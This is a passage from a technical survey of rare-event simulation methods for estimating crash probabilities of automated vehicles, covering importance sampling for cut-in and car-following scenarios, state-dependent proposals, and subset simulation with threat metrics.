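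Zhao and colleagues ran the search separately for three bands of the other vehicle's speed: 5 to 15, 15 to 25 and 25 to 35 metres per second. They left the distribution of speed unchanged, so it cancels out of the likelihood ratio. With r for the reciprocal of the gap, t for the reciprocal of time to collision and v for speed, the weight of a cut-in is

L = [f(r) · f(t | v)] / [g(r) · g(t | v)]

The gap part of this weight grows enormously as the gap shrinks, because the proposal's exponential tail falls much faster than the traffic model's Pareto tail. The proposal almost never draws a gap of a few tens of centimetres, but one such test could outweigh all the others. The weight stays finite only because the rule excludes gaps below 0.1 metres. The effect on the estimate is probably small, because gaps of a few tens of centimetres are also very rare in the traffic model, but a proposal with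 a tail at least as heavy as the traffic model's would avoid the problem.

### The simulated car

The system under test was a model of a car with two driver-assistance functions. In normal driving, adaptive cruise control is set to keep the car two seconds behind the vehicle ahead, and it can accelerate or brake at up to 5 metres per second squared. Emergency braking takes over when the time to collision falls below a threshold that depends on the car's speed, and builds up to 10 metres per second squared in about 0.6 seconds. The car responds to each command with a lag of about 0.08 seconds.

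The emergency braking is modelled on that of a 2011 Volvo V60. T. I. Gorman reconstructed the braking rules from the owner's manual, Euro NCAP information, videos and track tests by the German motoring club ADAC. Zhao warns in his thesis against treating the results as a rigorous evaluation of the production car. The thesis caps braking at 8 metres per second squared, to allow for tyres and anti-lock brakes, whereas the paper lists 10. An attempt to reproduce the crash rate would ideally run both values.

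### Why the search changed the gap for conflicts and the time to collision for crashes

Zhao and colleagues counted a conflict whenever the car came within 30 feet (9.1 metres) of the rear of the vehicle that had cut in, and a crash whenever the gap fell to zero. The two definitions led to quite different proposal distributions.

For conflicts, the search raised the mean of the reciprocal gap by about 0.12 per metre in all three speed bands and left the time to collision almost unchanged. If conflicts were just the cut-ins that started closer than 9.1 metres (a reciprocal gap of 0.109 per metre), and the reciprocal gap were exponential, the update would raise the mean by 0.109 per metre, close to the observed increase. So most conflicts in the simulation were probably cut-ins that started too close, whatever the car did next. The shift is the same at every speed because speed has little effect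 on the gap in the traffic model.

For crashes, the search barely changed the gap but changed the time to collision by a different amount in each speed band. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the emergency brake, which responds to time to collision.

The physics of braking supports them. If the car starts braking at the moment of the cut-in, with the build-up described above, it needs a time to collision of at least about 0.5 seconds to avoid a crash at a closing speed of 5 metres per second, 0.8 seconds at 10, and 1.3 seconds at 20. A cut-in 3 metres ahead with a closing speed of 1 metre per second is a conflict, but the car has 3 seconds and easily avoids a crash. It does crash when the cut-in is 24 metres ahead with a closing speed of 20 metres per second, which is well outside the conflict zone at the start but leaves only 1.2 seconds.

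A proposal that suits one definition of failure may be bad for another. Before using the cross-entropy method, Zhao had tuned a proposal for crashes by hand. It needed 114,000 tests, about twice as many as the 57,700 that the cross-entropy proposal needed. When he used the hand-tuned proposal to estimate conflicts, it had not reached the required precision after 100,000 tests, although ordinary Monte Carlo reached it in 5,900.

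The last row of the table above gives the cause. The hand-tuned proposal produced many conflicts, but most were so extreme that their weights were tiny. For injuries, Zhao and colleagues successfully reused the cross-entropy proposal for crashes, since every injury in the simulation comes from a crash.

### How closely the results matched ordinary Monte Carlo

Zhao and colleagues also ran ordinary Monte Carlo on the same car and traffic model to estimate conflicts, crashes and injuries. In each case, their graphs show the two estimates settling at about the same level, and they conclude that importance sampling is unbiased. They do not report the size of the remaining difference.

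The comparison could not have been very precise anyway, because both methods stopped once the relative half-width fell below 20% at 80% confidence. The difference between two independent estimates with that much uncertainty has an uncertainty of about 28%, so the comparison would reveal a gross mistake in the weights but could easily miss an error of 10 or 15%. Zhao defends the 80% level in his thesis with a trial that treated the result of 200,000 importance-sampling tests as the truth. Above 80% confidence, the number of tests kept rising almost linearly while the actual error fell only slowly.

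The study reports that the method cuts the number of test miles needed by a factor of roughly 2,000 to 20,000. But the agreement between the two estimates does not show that real cut-ins follow the traffic model, because both estimates use the same fitted distributions and an error in the fit would shift both.

### Proposals made of several pieces

A single exponential distribution only crudely approximates the ideal proposal. In the simplified example, 60% of the tests drawn from the proposal with mean 11 fall below X = 10 and give no information about crashes. A single exponential also models traffic crudely, because ordinary cut-ins dominate the fit.

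Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of Automated Vehicles in the Frontal Cut-in Scenario*, dealt with both problems by splitting each distribution into pieces, fitting each piece separately to the data in its range, and weighting it by its share of the events. They used three exponential pieces for the reciprocal of the gap. For the reciprocal of time to collision, they used a mixture of two normal distributions for the more common values and an exponential for the tail. The fitted density has small jumps where the pieces join.

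Each piece can have its own exponential tilt, because a tilted exponential piece is still exponential and a tilted normal piece is still normal with its centre moved. In the simplified example, this flexibility allows a proposal that puts 90% of tests above X = 8, with an average of 11 there, and the other 10% below 8 in case some milder cut-ins also cause crashes. This proposal needs about 119 tests instead of 546.

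The reduction in tests was smaller for the simulated car. Over ten repetitions, the piecewise proposal needed 7,840 tests on average, 36% fewer than the 12,320 needed with a single exponential proposal. (The reduction is given as about 33% in the paper's conclusion and is 44% in a single run shown in its graphs.) Ordinary Monte Carlo would have needed about 55 million tests.

The change in the traffic model may matter more than the saving. With the piecewise model, Huang and colleagues estimated a crash probability of 7.4 in ten million cut-ins. The single-distribution model of Zhao and colleagues gives about 67 in ten million, nine times as high. Part of the difference may come from the simulated cars, which may not have been identical. Still, two reasonable fits to the same recordings can evidently give crash probabilities that differ by far more than the 20% that the stopping rule allows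 for sampling error.

More recent work on the cross-entropy method also uses mixtures, partly to handle failures in several separate regions. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) starts with 20 components, selects how many to keep as the search goes on, and uses 1,000 tests per round. One of its test problems has four separate failure regions, which a single tilted exponential would fit poorly because it can only move probability in one direction.

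### A different search and a correction for the fit

Xu, Zou and Sun (2018), in *Accelerated testing for automated vehicles safety evaluation in cut-in scenarios*, repeated the lane-change study with data from Shanghai and changed two parts of it. They found 32,104 cut-ins in more than 500,000 kilometres of driving recorded between December 2012 and December 2015, using the same selection rules as in Ann Arbor. They also used the same types of distribution and the same model of the car, but estimated only conflicts.

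Xu and colleagues' first change was to minimise the number of tests directly, using the variance formula as the score, whereas the cross-entropy method reduces it indirectly by making the proposal resemble g*. They searched with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate settings, discards the poor ones, and combines and alters the good ones to make the next generation. To check the answer, they also calculated the score across a grid of settings.

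This proposal needed an average of 286 tests over ten runs, and the cross-entropy proposal needed 435. Xu and colleagues report this as a 35% improvement in efficiency. Ordinary simulation with the recorded cut-ins needed 10,391 tests.

In the simplified example, the two aims give almost the same mean. The mean that minimises the number of tests is about 10.5 instead of 11, and it saves less than one test. The larger gain in Shanghai may come from the mismatch between the Pareto traffic model and the exponential proposal. Minimising the variance penalises a proposal whose tail falls too fast, while the cross-entropy method is much less sensitive to this. The genetic algorithm did choose a wide spread of gaps, raising the mean of the reciprocal gap by 0.34 per metre, nearly three times the shift that Zhao and colleagues found for conflicts in Ann Arbor.

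The second change addresses the fitted distributions. Earlier studies had checked importance sampling only against ordinary Monte Carlo on the same fitted model. When Xu and colleagues compared both methods with the recorded cut-ins instead, they found that the two agreed on a conflict rate different from the recorded one. They therefore adjust the estimate with a correction term:

τ = k₁ · (fitted mean of r − recorded mean of r) + k₂ · (fitted mean of t − recorded mean of t)

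They choose the constants k₁ and k₂ so that, on part of the data, the corrected estimate matches the conflict rate from the recorded events. They report that this makes the result 23% more accurate.

However, the published figures are hard to reconcile. According to the fitted Pareto distribution, about 2.5% of cut-ins start within 9 metres, the conflict distance in this study. Measuring a conflict rate of 2.5% would take only about 1,600 ordinary tests, whereas 10,391 tests correspond to a rate of about 0.4%. Either the fitted distribution greatly overstates how often people cut in that close, or the simulation did not count cars that were already within that distance at the start.

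A more basic limit is that calibrating the correction requires a failure rate that can be estimated from the recordings. This is possible for conflicts, since at a rate of 0.4% the 32,104 Shanghai cut-ins contain about 125 of them. But at the crash rate that Zhao and colleagues estimated, the same cut-ins would contain about 0.2 crashes, too few to calibrate against. The correction term also compares only the means of the distributions, and two distributions with the same mean can have very different tails. Xu and colleagues leave out crashes and injuries on the grounds that the analysis and conclusions would be similar, but this doesn't hold for their correction.

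## Importance sampling for car-following, where danger builds over time

In a cut-in, random values are drawn only once, when the other vehicle crosses the lane marking. In car-following, the model adds new random noise to the lead car's acceleration at every step, for up to 119 steps. A crash requires many draws that together bring the lead car to a speed and distance the tested car can't handle.

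In car-following, the tester has to choose a distribution for each of 118 draws, whereas the cross-entropy search for a cut-in only had to choose new means for two numbers. The right choice at one step also depends on the choices at the others, because a burst of acceleration cancels a burst of braking.

The weights also behave differently. With f and g as before, and w₁, w₂ and so on for the noise at each step, the likelihood ratio of a whole test is a product:

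L = [f(w₁)/g(w₁)] · [f(w₂)/g(w₂)] · [f(w₃)/g(w₃)] · …

This is sequential importance sampling. The tested car responds to the lead car by the same rules under both distributions, so its terms cancel from the weight, and the tester can compute the weight without looking inside the driving software. However, the per-step ratios multiply, so small distortions compound. A ratio of 1.1 at each of 118 steps gives a weight of about 77,000, and a ratio of 0.9 gives about four millionths.

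### Why making the noise wilder fails

As a baseline in their car-following study, Zhao and colleagues took the obvious approach of making the lead car more erratic, but the estimated crash rate had not converged after a million simulations. They replaced the bell-shaped noise with a uniform distribution six standard deviations wide, centred on the same mean, so that strong braking and strong acceleration became as common as mild changes.

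Zhao explains in his thesis that most of the lead car's accelerations cancelled out. It sped up and braked in quick succession, so its speed changed little and the tested car followed without trouble. The tests that did end in a crash mostly had tiny likelihood ratios.

With this proposal, the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio averages about −0.63 per step. Over 118 steps that adds up to −74, so a typical full-length test has a weight of about 10⁻³². The crash probability in this study is around 10⁻⁷, so nearly all of the estimate has to come from a few rare tests with weights many orders of magnitude larger than typical, and a million simulations are unlikely to contain them.

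The uniform proposal also breaks the coverage condition, because it never draws noise more than three standard deviations from the mean. Such draws are rare at any one step, but about 27% of full-length sequences from the traffic model contain at least one. The simulation would have missed every crash involving such a draw, no matter how many sequences it ran.

### Shifting the mean

A small change at every step works much better if all the changes point the same way. Suppose a test consists of 100 draws of noise, each from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the test fails if the draws add up to 40 or more. The total has a standard deviation of 10, so failure is a four-standard-deviation event with a probability of 3.17 in 100,000. These are the numbers of tests needed at the usual precision:

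| Proposal for each draw | Tests needed |
|---|---|
| Traffic model unchanged | 1.3 million |
| Standard deviation 4.5% larger (the best choice of spread) | 910,000 |
| Standard deviation 20% larger | 13 million |
| Mean moved from 0 to 0.4 | 185 |

Moving the mean to 0.4 barely changes any single draw, but it raises the average total to 40, so half the tests fail. Raising the standard deviation by 20% instead makes failures only about 14 times as common, because the extra noise still cancels. The weights also vary so much that the estimate has ten times the variance of ordinary Monte Carlo.

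Zhao and colleagues likewise shift the mean and leave the spread alone. They do this because the relative half-width then grows at most polynomially as the failure gets rarer, and because standard software can find a good shift. In the example, if failure required a total of 80, its probability would be about 6 in 10¹⁶, but the best shift would still need only 382 tests. In *Beyond exponential tilting*, Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026) derived the exact rate at which the relative half-width grows for shifted normal noise, and proposed corrections that use the shape of the failure boundary to stop this growth.

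A change of spread that also correlated the draws could favour persistent braking over random jolts, but for 118 draws it would need a covariance matrix with about 7,000 separate entries. According to *Optimal projection to improve parametric importance sampling in high dimension* (2021), having to estimate such matrices is one reason adaptive importance sampling can fail in high dimensions.

### Finding the likeliest crash

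In the example every draw matters equally, so every draw gets the same shift. In car-following, some moments matter more than others. To find the right shift for each step, Zhao and colleagues describe the lead car, the tested car and its controller together as a linear system with five quantities:

- the lead car's acceleration
- the lead car's speed
- the tested car's speed
- the force driving or braking the tested car
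- the gap between the cars

All but the first are measured as departures from steady driving at 20 metres per second with a gap of 40 metres. If X is the list of five, then

X(next) = A · X(now) + B · w

where the matrix A holds the coefficients of the lead-car model, the vehicle's response to force, and the controller's settings. B feeds the noise w into the lead car's acceleration. The controller sets the force from the error in the gap, the accumulated error, and the speed difference between the cars. (The paper and the thesis print different coefficients for the force. The thesis version does not subtract the previous step's speed difference when it updates the force, so the paper's coefficients are the ones to reuse.)

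In a linear system, the gap at any later step is a constant plus a weighted sum of all the noise so far. "The cars have collided by step 60" therefore becomes a single linear condition on the first 59 draws. Many sequences satisfy it, and the method looks for the most probable one. The probability density of a noise sequence is proportional to

exp(−(w₁² + w₂² + …) / 2σ²)

so the most probable sequence is the one with the smallest sum of squares. The calculation for a crash by step k is then:

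minimise w₁² + w₂² + … , subject to gap(k) ≤ 0 and the physical limits

The limits keep both cars' speeds between 1 and 50 metres per second, accelerations within 9.81 metres per second squared, and the disturbance at each step within 1.2 metres per second squared, about three standard deviations. Minimising a sum of squares under linear conditions is a quadratic program with one solution, which standard software finds reliably. Without the physical limits, the disturbance at each step would be proportional to that step's influence on the final gap.

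The solution sets how far the mean of the noise is shifted at each step. If the most likely crash has noise of −0.5 at step 40, the proposal at step 40 is a normal distribution with mean −0.5 and the original standard deviation. The noise still varies around this sequence, so the tests also cover crashes near the most likely one. For conflicts, the same optimization problem uses the conflict distance of 9.1 metres in place of zero.

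### Drawing the crash step at random

The program needs a crash step, but real crashes can happen at any time. If a tester fixed the crash at step 100, the program would put most of the push into the later part of the test, because the controller keeps correcting the gap and disturbances from long before the crash have little effect. Crashes at step 40 would still be rare, and the few that occurred would have weights far above γ. Most runs would contain no such crashes, so their estimates would be too low.

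Zhao and colleagues therefore solve the program in advance for every possible crash step, starting from the earliest at which a crash is physically possible. Each test then goes as follows:

1. Draw a crash step k at random, with every feasible step equally likely.
2. Run the simulation with the lead car's noise shifted by the sequence for that k.
3. Record whether a crash happened, at whatever step it happened.
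4. Compute the weight and update the estimate.

The weight in step 4 must not depend on which k the computer happened to draw, since the same sequence of noise could have come from any of them. The denominator is the average density over all the candidates:

L = f(w) / [average over k of g_k(w)]

This average also protects against extreme weights. With M candidate steps, a test's weight is at most M times the smallest weight it would get under any single candidate sequence, and M is at most 119. Mixing reduces efficiency somewhat, but a crash near any of the candidate sequences gets a moderate weight.

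Failures can differ in more than crash timing. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) groups the car-following method with others that aim at "dominating points", the most likely failures that together cover every part of the failure region. If a method omits one, its theoretical variance can be enormous. Suppose the test in the example above also fails when the total falls to −50 or below, and the shift stays at 0.4. A test that ended at −50 would have a weight of about 10¹², and by the variance formula the method would need some 6 × 10¹⁶ tests, far more than ordinary Monte Carlo. *Efficient importance sampling for Monte Carlo evaluation of exceedance probabilities* handles such cases by mixing several shifted distributions, much as the random crash step does.

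In practice, no test would ever end at −50. The estimate would settle after about 185 tests, and it would be less than 1% below the true value because the second kind of failure is so rare. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) shows this in experiments where estimators that omit a dominating point perform well despite their enormous theoretical variance. Missing a kind of failure is harmful when that kind is common. If the second boundary were at −40, the estimate would settle just as quickly at half the true probability, and nobody could detect the error from the test results.

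### The manoeuvre that causes the crashes

With the shifted proposal, the crash estimate reached the usual precision after 3,840 tests, while ordinary Monte Carlo needed 430 million. The reported speed-ups range from about 300 times for conflicts to over 100,000 times for crashes and injuries. In each case, both methods converged to about the same value.

In many of the crashes, the lead car first speeds up and opens a larger gap. The tested car accelerates to catch up and overshoots, just as the lead car brakes hard. Both cars behave normally until that final braking. Zhao and colleagues point out that neither the Euro NCAP protocols nor the ISO standard tests contained this pattern, and suggest that certification tests might adopt some of the manoeuvres.

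Part of the danger may come from the simulated controller. As written in the equations, it aims for a fixed gap of 40 metres, which is two seconds at the starting speed. Once the lead car has sped up to 30 metres per second, that gap is only 1.3 seconds. This manoeuvre would be less dangerous with a controller that lengthened its gap as speed increased.

The published parameters give two different lengths for a test. They list 119 steps of 0.3 seconds, which is about 36 seconds, but also a duration of 114 seconds. The choice between them changes the crash rate per mile by a factor of about three.

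### What the method needs to know about the tested car

To write the matrix A, the tester needs the controller's settings and a linear model of how the vehicle responds. Zhao had both because he built the simulated car. He replaced the cruise control and emergency brake of the cut-in study with a single controller for everyday and emergency driving. The earlier brake's on-off trigger is not linear, so it would not fit into A. He suggests combining the method with more detailed simulators for greater accuracy.

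A tester could compute the shifts from a rough linear model, test the real software with them, and still get an unbiased estimate, because the weights contain only the lead car's noise. But a poor model makes the proposal inefficient. In the 100-draw example, suppose the model puts the failure boundary at 40 but the real car fails only at 60. The shift of 0.4 would then need about 2,800 tests, ten times as many as the correct shift. Getting the timing or kind of manoeuvre wrong can be worse, because the shifts may steer the tests away from the real car's common crashes.

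When the driving software is a black box, such as a large neural network, the tester has no equations from which to build A and little basis for judging how accurate a linear approximation is. The software may also fail in several unrelated ways. Li and colleagues note that the requirement of a single dominating failure is hard to verify in high dimensions, and that if it does not hold, a shifted proposal can give estimates with a larger variance than ordinary Monte Carlo.

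### Choosing the proposal from the current state

The shifts are also fixed before each test begins. If chance has left the tested car unusually far behind by step 50, the lead car still follows the planned sequence, even though a different one would now be more likely to cause a crash. *Efficient Rare-event Simulation for Perpetuities* (2012), which concerns sums of randomly discounted payments, reports that fixed proposals that look reasonable in theory performed poorly. Its remedy is to check the current state at each step and stop using the altered distribution before a large weight builds up.

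The ideal rule of this kind is simple to state. Let v(s) be the probability that a test now in state s ends in failure, if traffic behaves normally from here on. The proposal should draw the next disturbance x, which leads to state s′, with probability

g(x | s) = f(x | s) · v(s′) / v(s)

Suppose the present chance of a crash is 1 in 10,000, and hard braking by the lead car, which has a probability of 0.001, would raise it to 1 in 100. Under the proposal, the lead car then brakes hard with probability 0.001 × 100 = 0.1. Each step multiplies the weight by v(s)/v(s′), the crash probability before the step divided by the crash probability after it. When these ratios are multiplied together, every v cancels except the first, which is γ, and the last, which is 1 because the test has crashed. Every test therefore ends in a crash with a weight of exactly γ, as under the ideal proposal for a cut-in.

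Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, prove this result and compute v by working backwards from the crash states. They studied a car turning left across traffic and divided each vehicle's position and speed into 15 values. With one other vehicle, 16.7% of their tests ended in a crash, against 0.8% for ordinary Monte Carlo and 5% for a uniform proposal. The uniform proposal's crashes were again far less likely in real traffic. The ideal rule would make every test crash wherever a crash is possible, so the grid evidently gives a rough approximation of that rule. They measured how many failures the method finds and left estimating the probability of those failures to future work.

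The calculation requires a simulator that can start in any state and a tested car whose next action depends only on the present state, but it does not require the controller's equations. If the car's software tracks objects over several seconds, its memory would have to be part of the state. The grid also grows quickly with the number of vehicles. Two vehicles with 900 states each give 810,000 combinations.

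*Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles, Part II* (Feng, Feng and colleagues, 2019) applies the same idea to car-following, but computes v for a standard model of human car-following, fitted to driving data, as a substitute for the vehicle under test. The state consists of the lead car's speed, the gap and the closing speed, which have 45,885 combinations, and reinforcement learning computes the values in about 20 minutes. In one dangerous state, with a gap of 6 metres at 38 metres per second, the proposal most often has the lead car brake at 3.4 metres per second squared. Braking at the maximum of 4 would be more dangerous but is rarer in traffic.

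Feng and colleagues then tested the simulated car from the cut-in study, with its emergency brake, and reached a relative half-width of 20% after 50 tests. Ordinary Monte Carlo took 18.75 million tests to do the same. The proposal occasionally draws actions that are harmless according to the substitute model, in case the tested car crashes there, but 50 tests contain few such draws. The estimate's agreement with ordinary Monte Carlo is therefore better evidence of its accuracy than the half-width is. They report that efficiency depends mainly on how much the substitute differs from the tested car.

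*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* uses neither the grid nor the substitute. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer train neural networks that take the current state and return the mean and spread of the next disturbance, learning only from the outcomes of simulated tests. In one of their four problems, a car approaches a pedestrian at a crosswalk over 100 steps, with five disturbances at each step and a failure probability of 5.9 in 100,000. With 50,000 tests, their estimates were off by 9% on average, compared with 22% for a cross-entropy proposal that ignored the state and 28% for ordinary Monte Carlo.

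The paper's simplest problem, a pendulum that can fall to the left or the right, shows how a proposal can miss one kind of failure. The proposal that ignored the state learned to push in only one direction, and its estimates were 54% too low but varied little between runs. The state-dependent proposal pushed whichever way the pendulum was already leaning, found both kinds of fall, and was off by 6%. The comparison can't resolve errors much smaller than that, because the reference value came from ten million ordinary tests with only about 200 failures.

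The crosswalk car used a simple published driving rule. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that learned importance sampling had previously worked only on planners of that kind. In the paper's tests on a commercial self-driving truck system, the method found failures that ordinary Monte Carlo testing did not.

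## Subset simulation: reaching failures in stages

Importance sampling requires the tester to find a proposal distribution that covers every common kind of failure. Subset simulation doesn't need one. It starts from ordinary tests, keeps the most dangerous tenth, generates more tests like those, and repeats this until crashes are common. Multiplying the shares kept at each stage gives the failure probability.

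Siu-Kui Au and James Beck published the method in 2001 for earthquake engineering, but the idea behind it is older. Bect, Li and Vazquez (2016), in *Bayesian subset simulation*, trace it to multilevel splitting, which copies simulated runs that have got part of the way to a rare event. Beck and Zuev credit splitting to Kahn and Harris.

### The algorithm

Zuev (2015), in *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation*, introduces the idea with coin flips. The probability of ten heads in a row is 1 in 1,024, so estimating it directly takes many thousands of attempts. But the probability of each further head, given the heads before it, is one half. A few hundred flips are enough to estimate that, and multiplying the ten probabilities gives 1/1,024.

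For driving tests, let F be the set of tests that fail, and place a series of larger sets around it, each inside the one before: F₁ contains F₂, F₂ contains F₃, and so on down to F. Then

γ = P(F₁) · P(F₂ | F₁) · … · P(F | F_L)

where P(F₂ | F₁) is the probability that a test belongs to F₂ given that it belongs to F₁, and L is the number of sets around F.

A limit-state function defines the sets. It gives every test a number that falls as the test comes closer to failure, with zero or below meaning failure. In the simplified cut-in, the car crashes when the danger X exceeds 10, so 10 − X will do. Each set then consists of the tests that score below some threshold. Nobody knows good thresholds in advance, so the algorithm sets them as it goes, with a fixed share p₀, usually 10%, passing each one:

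1. Draw n tests, say 1,000, from the traffic model and run them.
2. Sort them by the limit-state function and put the threshold midway between the 100th and the 101st most dangerous. Exactly 100 tests pass.
3. Starting from each of these 100 survivors, generate nine new tests that also pass the threshold. Survivors and new tests together make 1,000 again.
4. Sort these, set the next threshold, and repeat.
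5. Stop at the first level where at least 10% of the tests are failures.

The estimate is p₀ᴸ multiplied by the share of failures at the last level.

Step 3 is the difficult one because the new tests must be distributed over the set F₁ as they would be in real traffic. Subset simulation does this with Markov chains, in which each new test is a random modification of the last. Drawing ordinary tests and discarding those outside the set would also work, but at the later levels almost all of them would fall outside it.

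Au and Beck's modified Metropolis algorithm changes a test in two steps. First, the computer draws a new value near the current one for each input separately. If the new value is more common in the traffic model, the computer accepts it. If it is less common, the computer accepts it with a probability equal to the new density divided by the old, and otherwise keeps the current value. Second, the computer runs the simulation with the resulting inputs. If the result crosses the current threshold, the new test becomes the next member of the chain. If it doesn't, the current test is counted again as the next member.

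Suppose the threshold in the simplified cut-in is X = 2.30 and the chain is at 3.1. If the next draw is 3.6, the ratio of the densities is e^(−0.5), so the chain moves there 61% of the time. If the draw is 2.0, it passes the density check automatically because it is more common in traffic, but it is below the threshold, so the chain stays at 3.1 and counts that value again.

Zuev proves that if one test in a chain follows the traffic model restricted to F₁, so does the next. Each chain starts from a survivor, which already follows this distribution because it was drawn from the traffic model and landed in F₁. The chains therefore need no warm-up period.

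Deciding on each input separately matters when there are many inputs. The original Metropolis algorithm accepts or rejects all the changes together. In a car-following test with 118 noise values, if each value took a random step of one standard deviation, the acceptance ratio would be a product of 118 ratios, typically around 10⁻²⁶, and the chain would almost never move. With separate decisions, about 70% of the values change at each step.

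This requires independent inputs, but dependent inputs can easily be generated from independent ones. In the Ann Arbor cut-in model, for example, time to collision depends on speed. The tester can draw three independent numbers, turn one into the speed, and use that speed to set the mean of the time to collision. The chains then modify the three independent numbers.

### The simplified cut-in in five levels

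These are the values that a run with 1,000 tests per level would give if there were no sampling error:

| Level | Tests drawn from | New tests | Next threshold | Probability of passing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | all cut-ins | 1,000 | X = 2.30 | 0.1 |
| 1 | X above 2.30 | 900 | X = 4.61 | 0.01 |
| 2 | X above 4.61 | 900 | X = 6.91 | 0.001 |
| 3 | X above 6.91 | 900 | X = 9.21 | 0.0001 |
| 4 | X above 9.21 | 900 | X = 10 (crash) | 0.0000454 |

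At level 3, about 45 of the 1,000 tests crash, which is fewer than 100, so the algorithm sets one more threshold. At level 4, about 454 crash, so it stops. The estimated crash probability is 0.1⁴ × 0.454, or 4.54 in 100,000. The run takes 1,000 + 4 × 900 = 4,600 tests. Ordinary Monte Carlo would produce an average of 0.2 crashes in that many tests.

The crashes at the last level occur in the same proportions as crashes in the traffic model and all have equal weight, so Sharp's comparison of failing tests with ordinary ones needed no weights.

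### How far the estimate scatters

Here, the spread of an estimate means its standard deviation divided by its average. The relative half-width of an 80% confidence interval is 1.28 times the spread.

If the tests at each level were independent, a factor p estimated from n tests would have a squared spread of (1−p)/(pn), as in ordinary Monte Carlo. The squared spreads of the factors add up. In the example, the four factors of 0.1 contribute 0.009 each and the last factor contributes 0.0012, for a total of 0.0372. The spread is the square root of this total, 19%.

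A real run does worse, because tests in the same chain resemble each other and some are exact repeats. Beck and Zuev give a formula that allows for this:

spread² = [(1 + c)(1 − p₀) / (N p₀)] · (ln γ / ln p₀)²

Here N is the total number of tests, and c measures how similar the tests within a chain are to each other, from 0 for independent tests to about 3 for well-tuned chains. In theory the exponent on the last bracket lies between 2 and 3, and numerical experiments support 2. With c = 3, the 4,600 tests give a spread of 38%, twice the ideal figure.

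Subset simulation would then need about 28,000 tests to reach the usual precision, compared with 904,000 for ordinary Monte Carlo. Importance sampling with a well-chosen proposal, the exponential with mean 11, needs only 546, about 50 times fewer than subset simulation. But subset simulation doesn't require the tester to know which family of distributions suits the crashes or where they lie.

The advantage over ordinary Monte Carlo grows as failures get rarer. When γ falls from one in a million to one in a billion, ordinary Monte Carlo needs 1,000 times as many tests, while subset simulation needs 2.25 times as many. At one in a million, Beck and Zuev estimate that subset simulation needs about 800 times fewer tests. Bect and colleagues calculate that 29,700 tests can replace 100 million at the same probability, a reduction of about 3,400-fold, but they assume the chains mix well enough for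 the tests to be nearly independent. The 1 + c term in the formula accounts for the factor of four between the two results.

Even 29,700 tests would take 206 days at ten minutes each. For simulators that slow, Bect and colleagues fit a statistical model to the limit-state function, run most of the algorithm on that model, and use the real simulator only where the model's uncertainty would meaningfully affect the estimate.

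Testers can influence the spread through the choice of p₀ and the size of the random steps. A smaller p₀ means fewer levels but a less accurate estimate of the factor at each. According to the formula, the best value is about 0.2, while 0.1 requires 10% more tests and 0.01 requires three times as many. If the steps are very short, the tests in a chain are almost identical, and if they are very long, most candidates fail to meet the threshold and the chain keeps repeating the same test. Zuev suggests making the steps about as large as the input's standard deviation, or tuning them until the chain accepts 30 to 50% of the candidates.

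In one of his examples, with two inputs and a failure probability of one in ten billion, 9,100 tests gave an estimate of 1.58 in ten billion. That is 58% too high, which is within the spread of about 63% that the formula predicts for a run of that size. In a similar problem with 1,000 inputs and 3,000 tests per level, the average of 100 runs almost matched the exact answer over the whole range he tried, down to about one in ten billion.

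The method also has a small bias. The survivors of one level are the starting points for the next, so errors in successive factors are linked and the product is slightly off on average (Bisgaard, Hewing and Domahidi, 2021, *A Risk Analysis Framework for Real-Time Control Systems*). Au and Beck showed that this bias shrinks as the number of tests grows. Setting the thresholds from the tests themselves has a similar effect. In the simplified cut-in, with 1,000 independent tests per level, it would make the estimate about 2% too high on average, which is small compared with the spread of 19% or more.

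### Ranking tests that did not crash

Importance sampling needs only a pass or fail result from each test, but that result can't be used to rank 1,000 tests that all passed. For driving, researchers usually build the limit-state function from a threat metric, a measure that collision-avoidance systems use to decide when to intervene. *On Statistical Methods for Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Åsljung, 2022) describes several. The simplest is the gap to the vehicle ahead. Time to collision also accounts for the closing speed. The brake threat number is the braking needed to avoid a collision divided by the braking available, so a value above 1 means braking can no longer prevent the collision.

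These metrics can disagree about which test was the most dangerous. Here are three cut-ins, with a maximum braking of 10 metres per second squared:

| Gap | Closing speed | Time to collision | Brake threat number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 1 m/s | 3.0 s | 0.02 |
| 5 m | 5 m/s | 1.0 s | 0.25 |
| 24 m | 20 m/s | 1.2 s | 0.83 |

The cut-in at 3 metres is the worst by gap, the one at 5 metres by time to collision, and the one at 24 metres by brake threat number. Only the cut-in at 24 metres would end in a crash for the simulated car from the Ann Arbor lane-change study. That car's brakes take time to build up, which the simple brake threat number ignores.

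If a tester used the smallest gap during the test as the limit-state function, the method would remain correct in principle, because every crash has a smallest gap of zero and would still belong to every set. But most samples kept at the first level would be slow, close cut-ins that are nearly harmless. Few chains would start near a fast cut-in at 24 metres, and with modest random steps the chains might not reach one in a run of practical length.

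Subset simulation uses only the order of the scores, so the same tests would survive if a tester squared every brake threat number. Åsljung contrasts this with extreme value theory, which estimates crash rates by extrapolating from near misses and gives results that depend on the values themselves.

Zhang, Peng, Zhao and Tseng applied subset simulation to lane changes in 2018 but estimated only collisions, according to Gyllenhammar and colleagues. In *On Automated Vehicle Collision Risk Estimation using Threat Metrics in Subset Simulation* (2021), Åsljung, Zandén and colleagues compared different metrics for an adaptive cruise control facing cut-ins, with ordinary Monte Carlo as the reference. All the metrics gave results relatively close to the reference, and those that measure how near the car is to an unavoidable collision did a little better. Åsljung suggests in a thesis that the choice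 of metric mattered less than in extreme value theory because subset simulation uses only the order in which a metric ranks the samples.

The choice of metric matters much more when the metric also defines failure. A predictive brake threat number assumes that both vehicles will keep their present acceleration, so it can exceed 1 in a cut-in that ends safely, for instance if the other car stops braking. Åsljung found that a version calculated after the test, from the positions and speeds that actually occurred, gave only a quarter as many failures. Even a precise estimate based on the predictive version is therefore not a crash rate.

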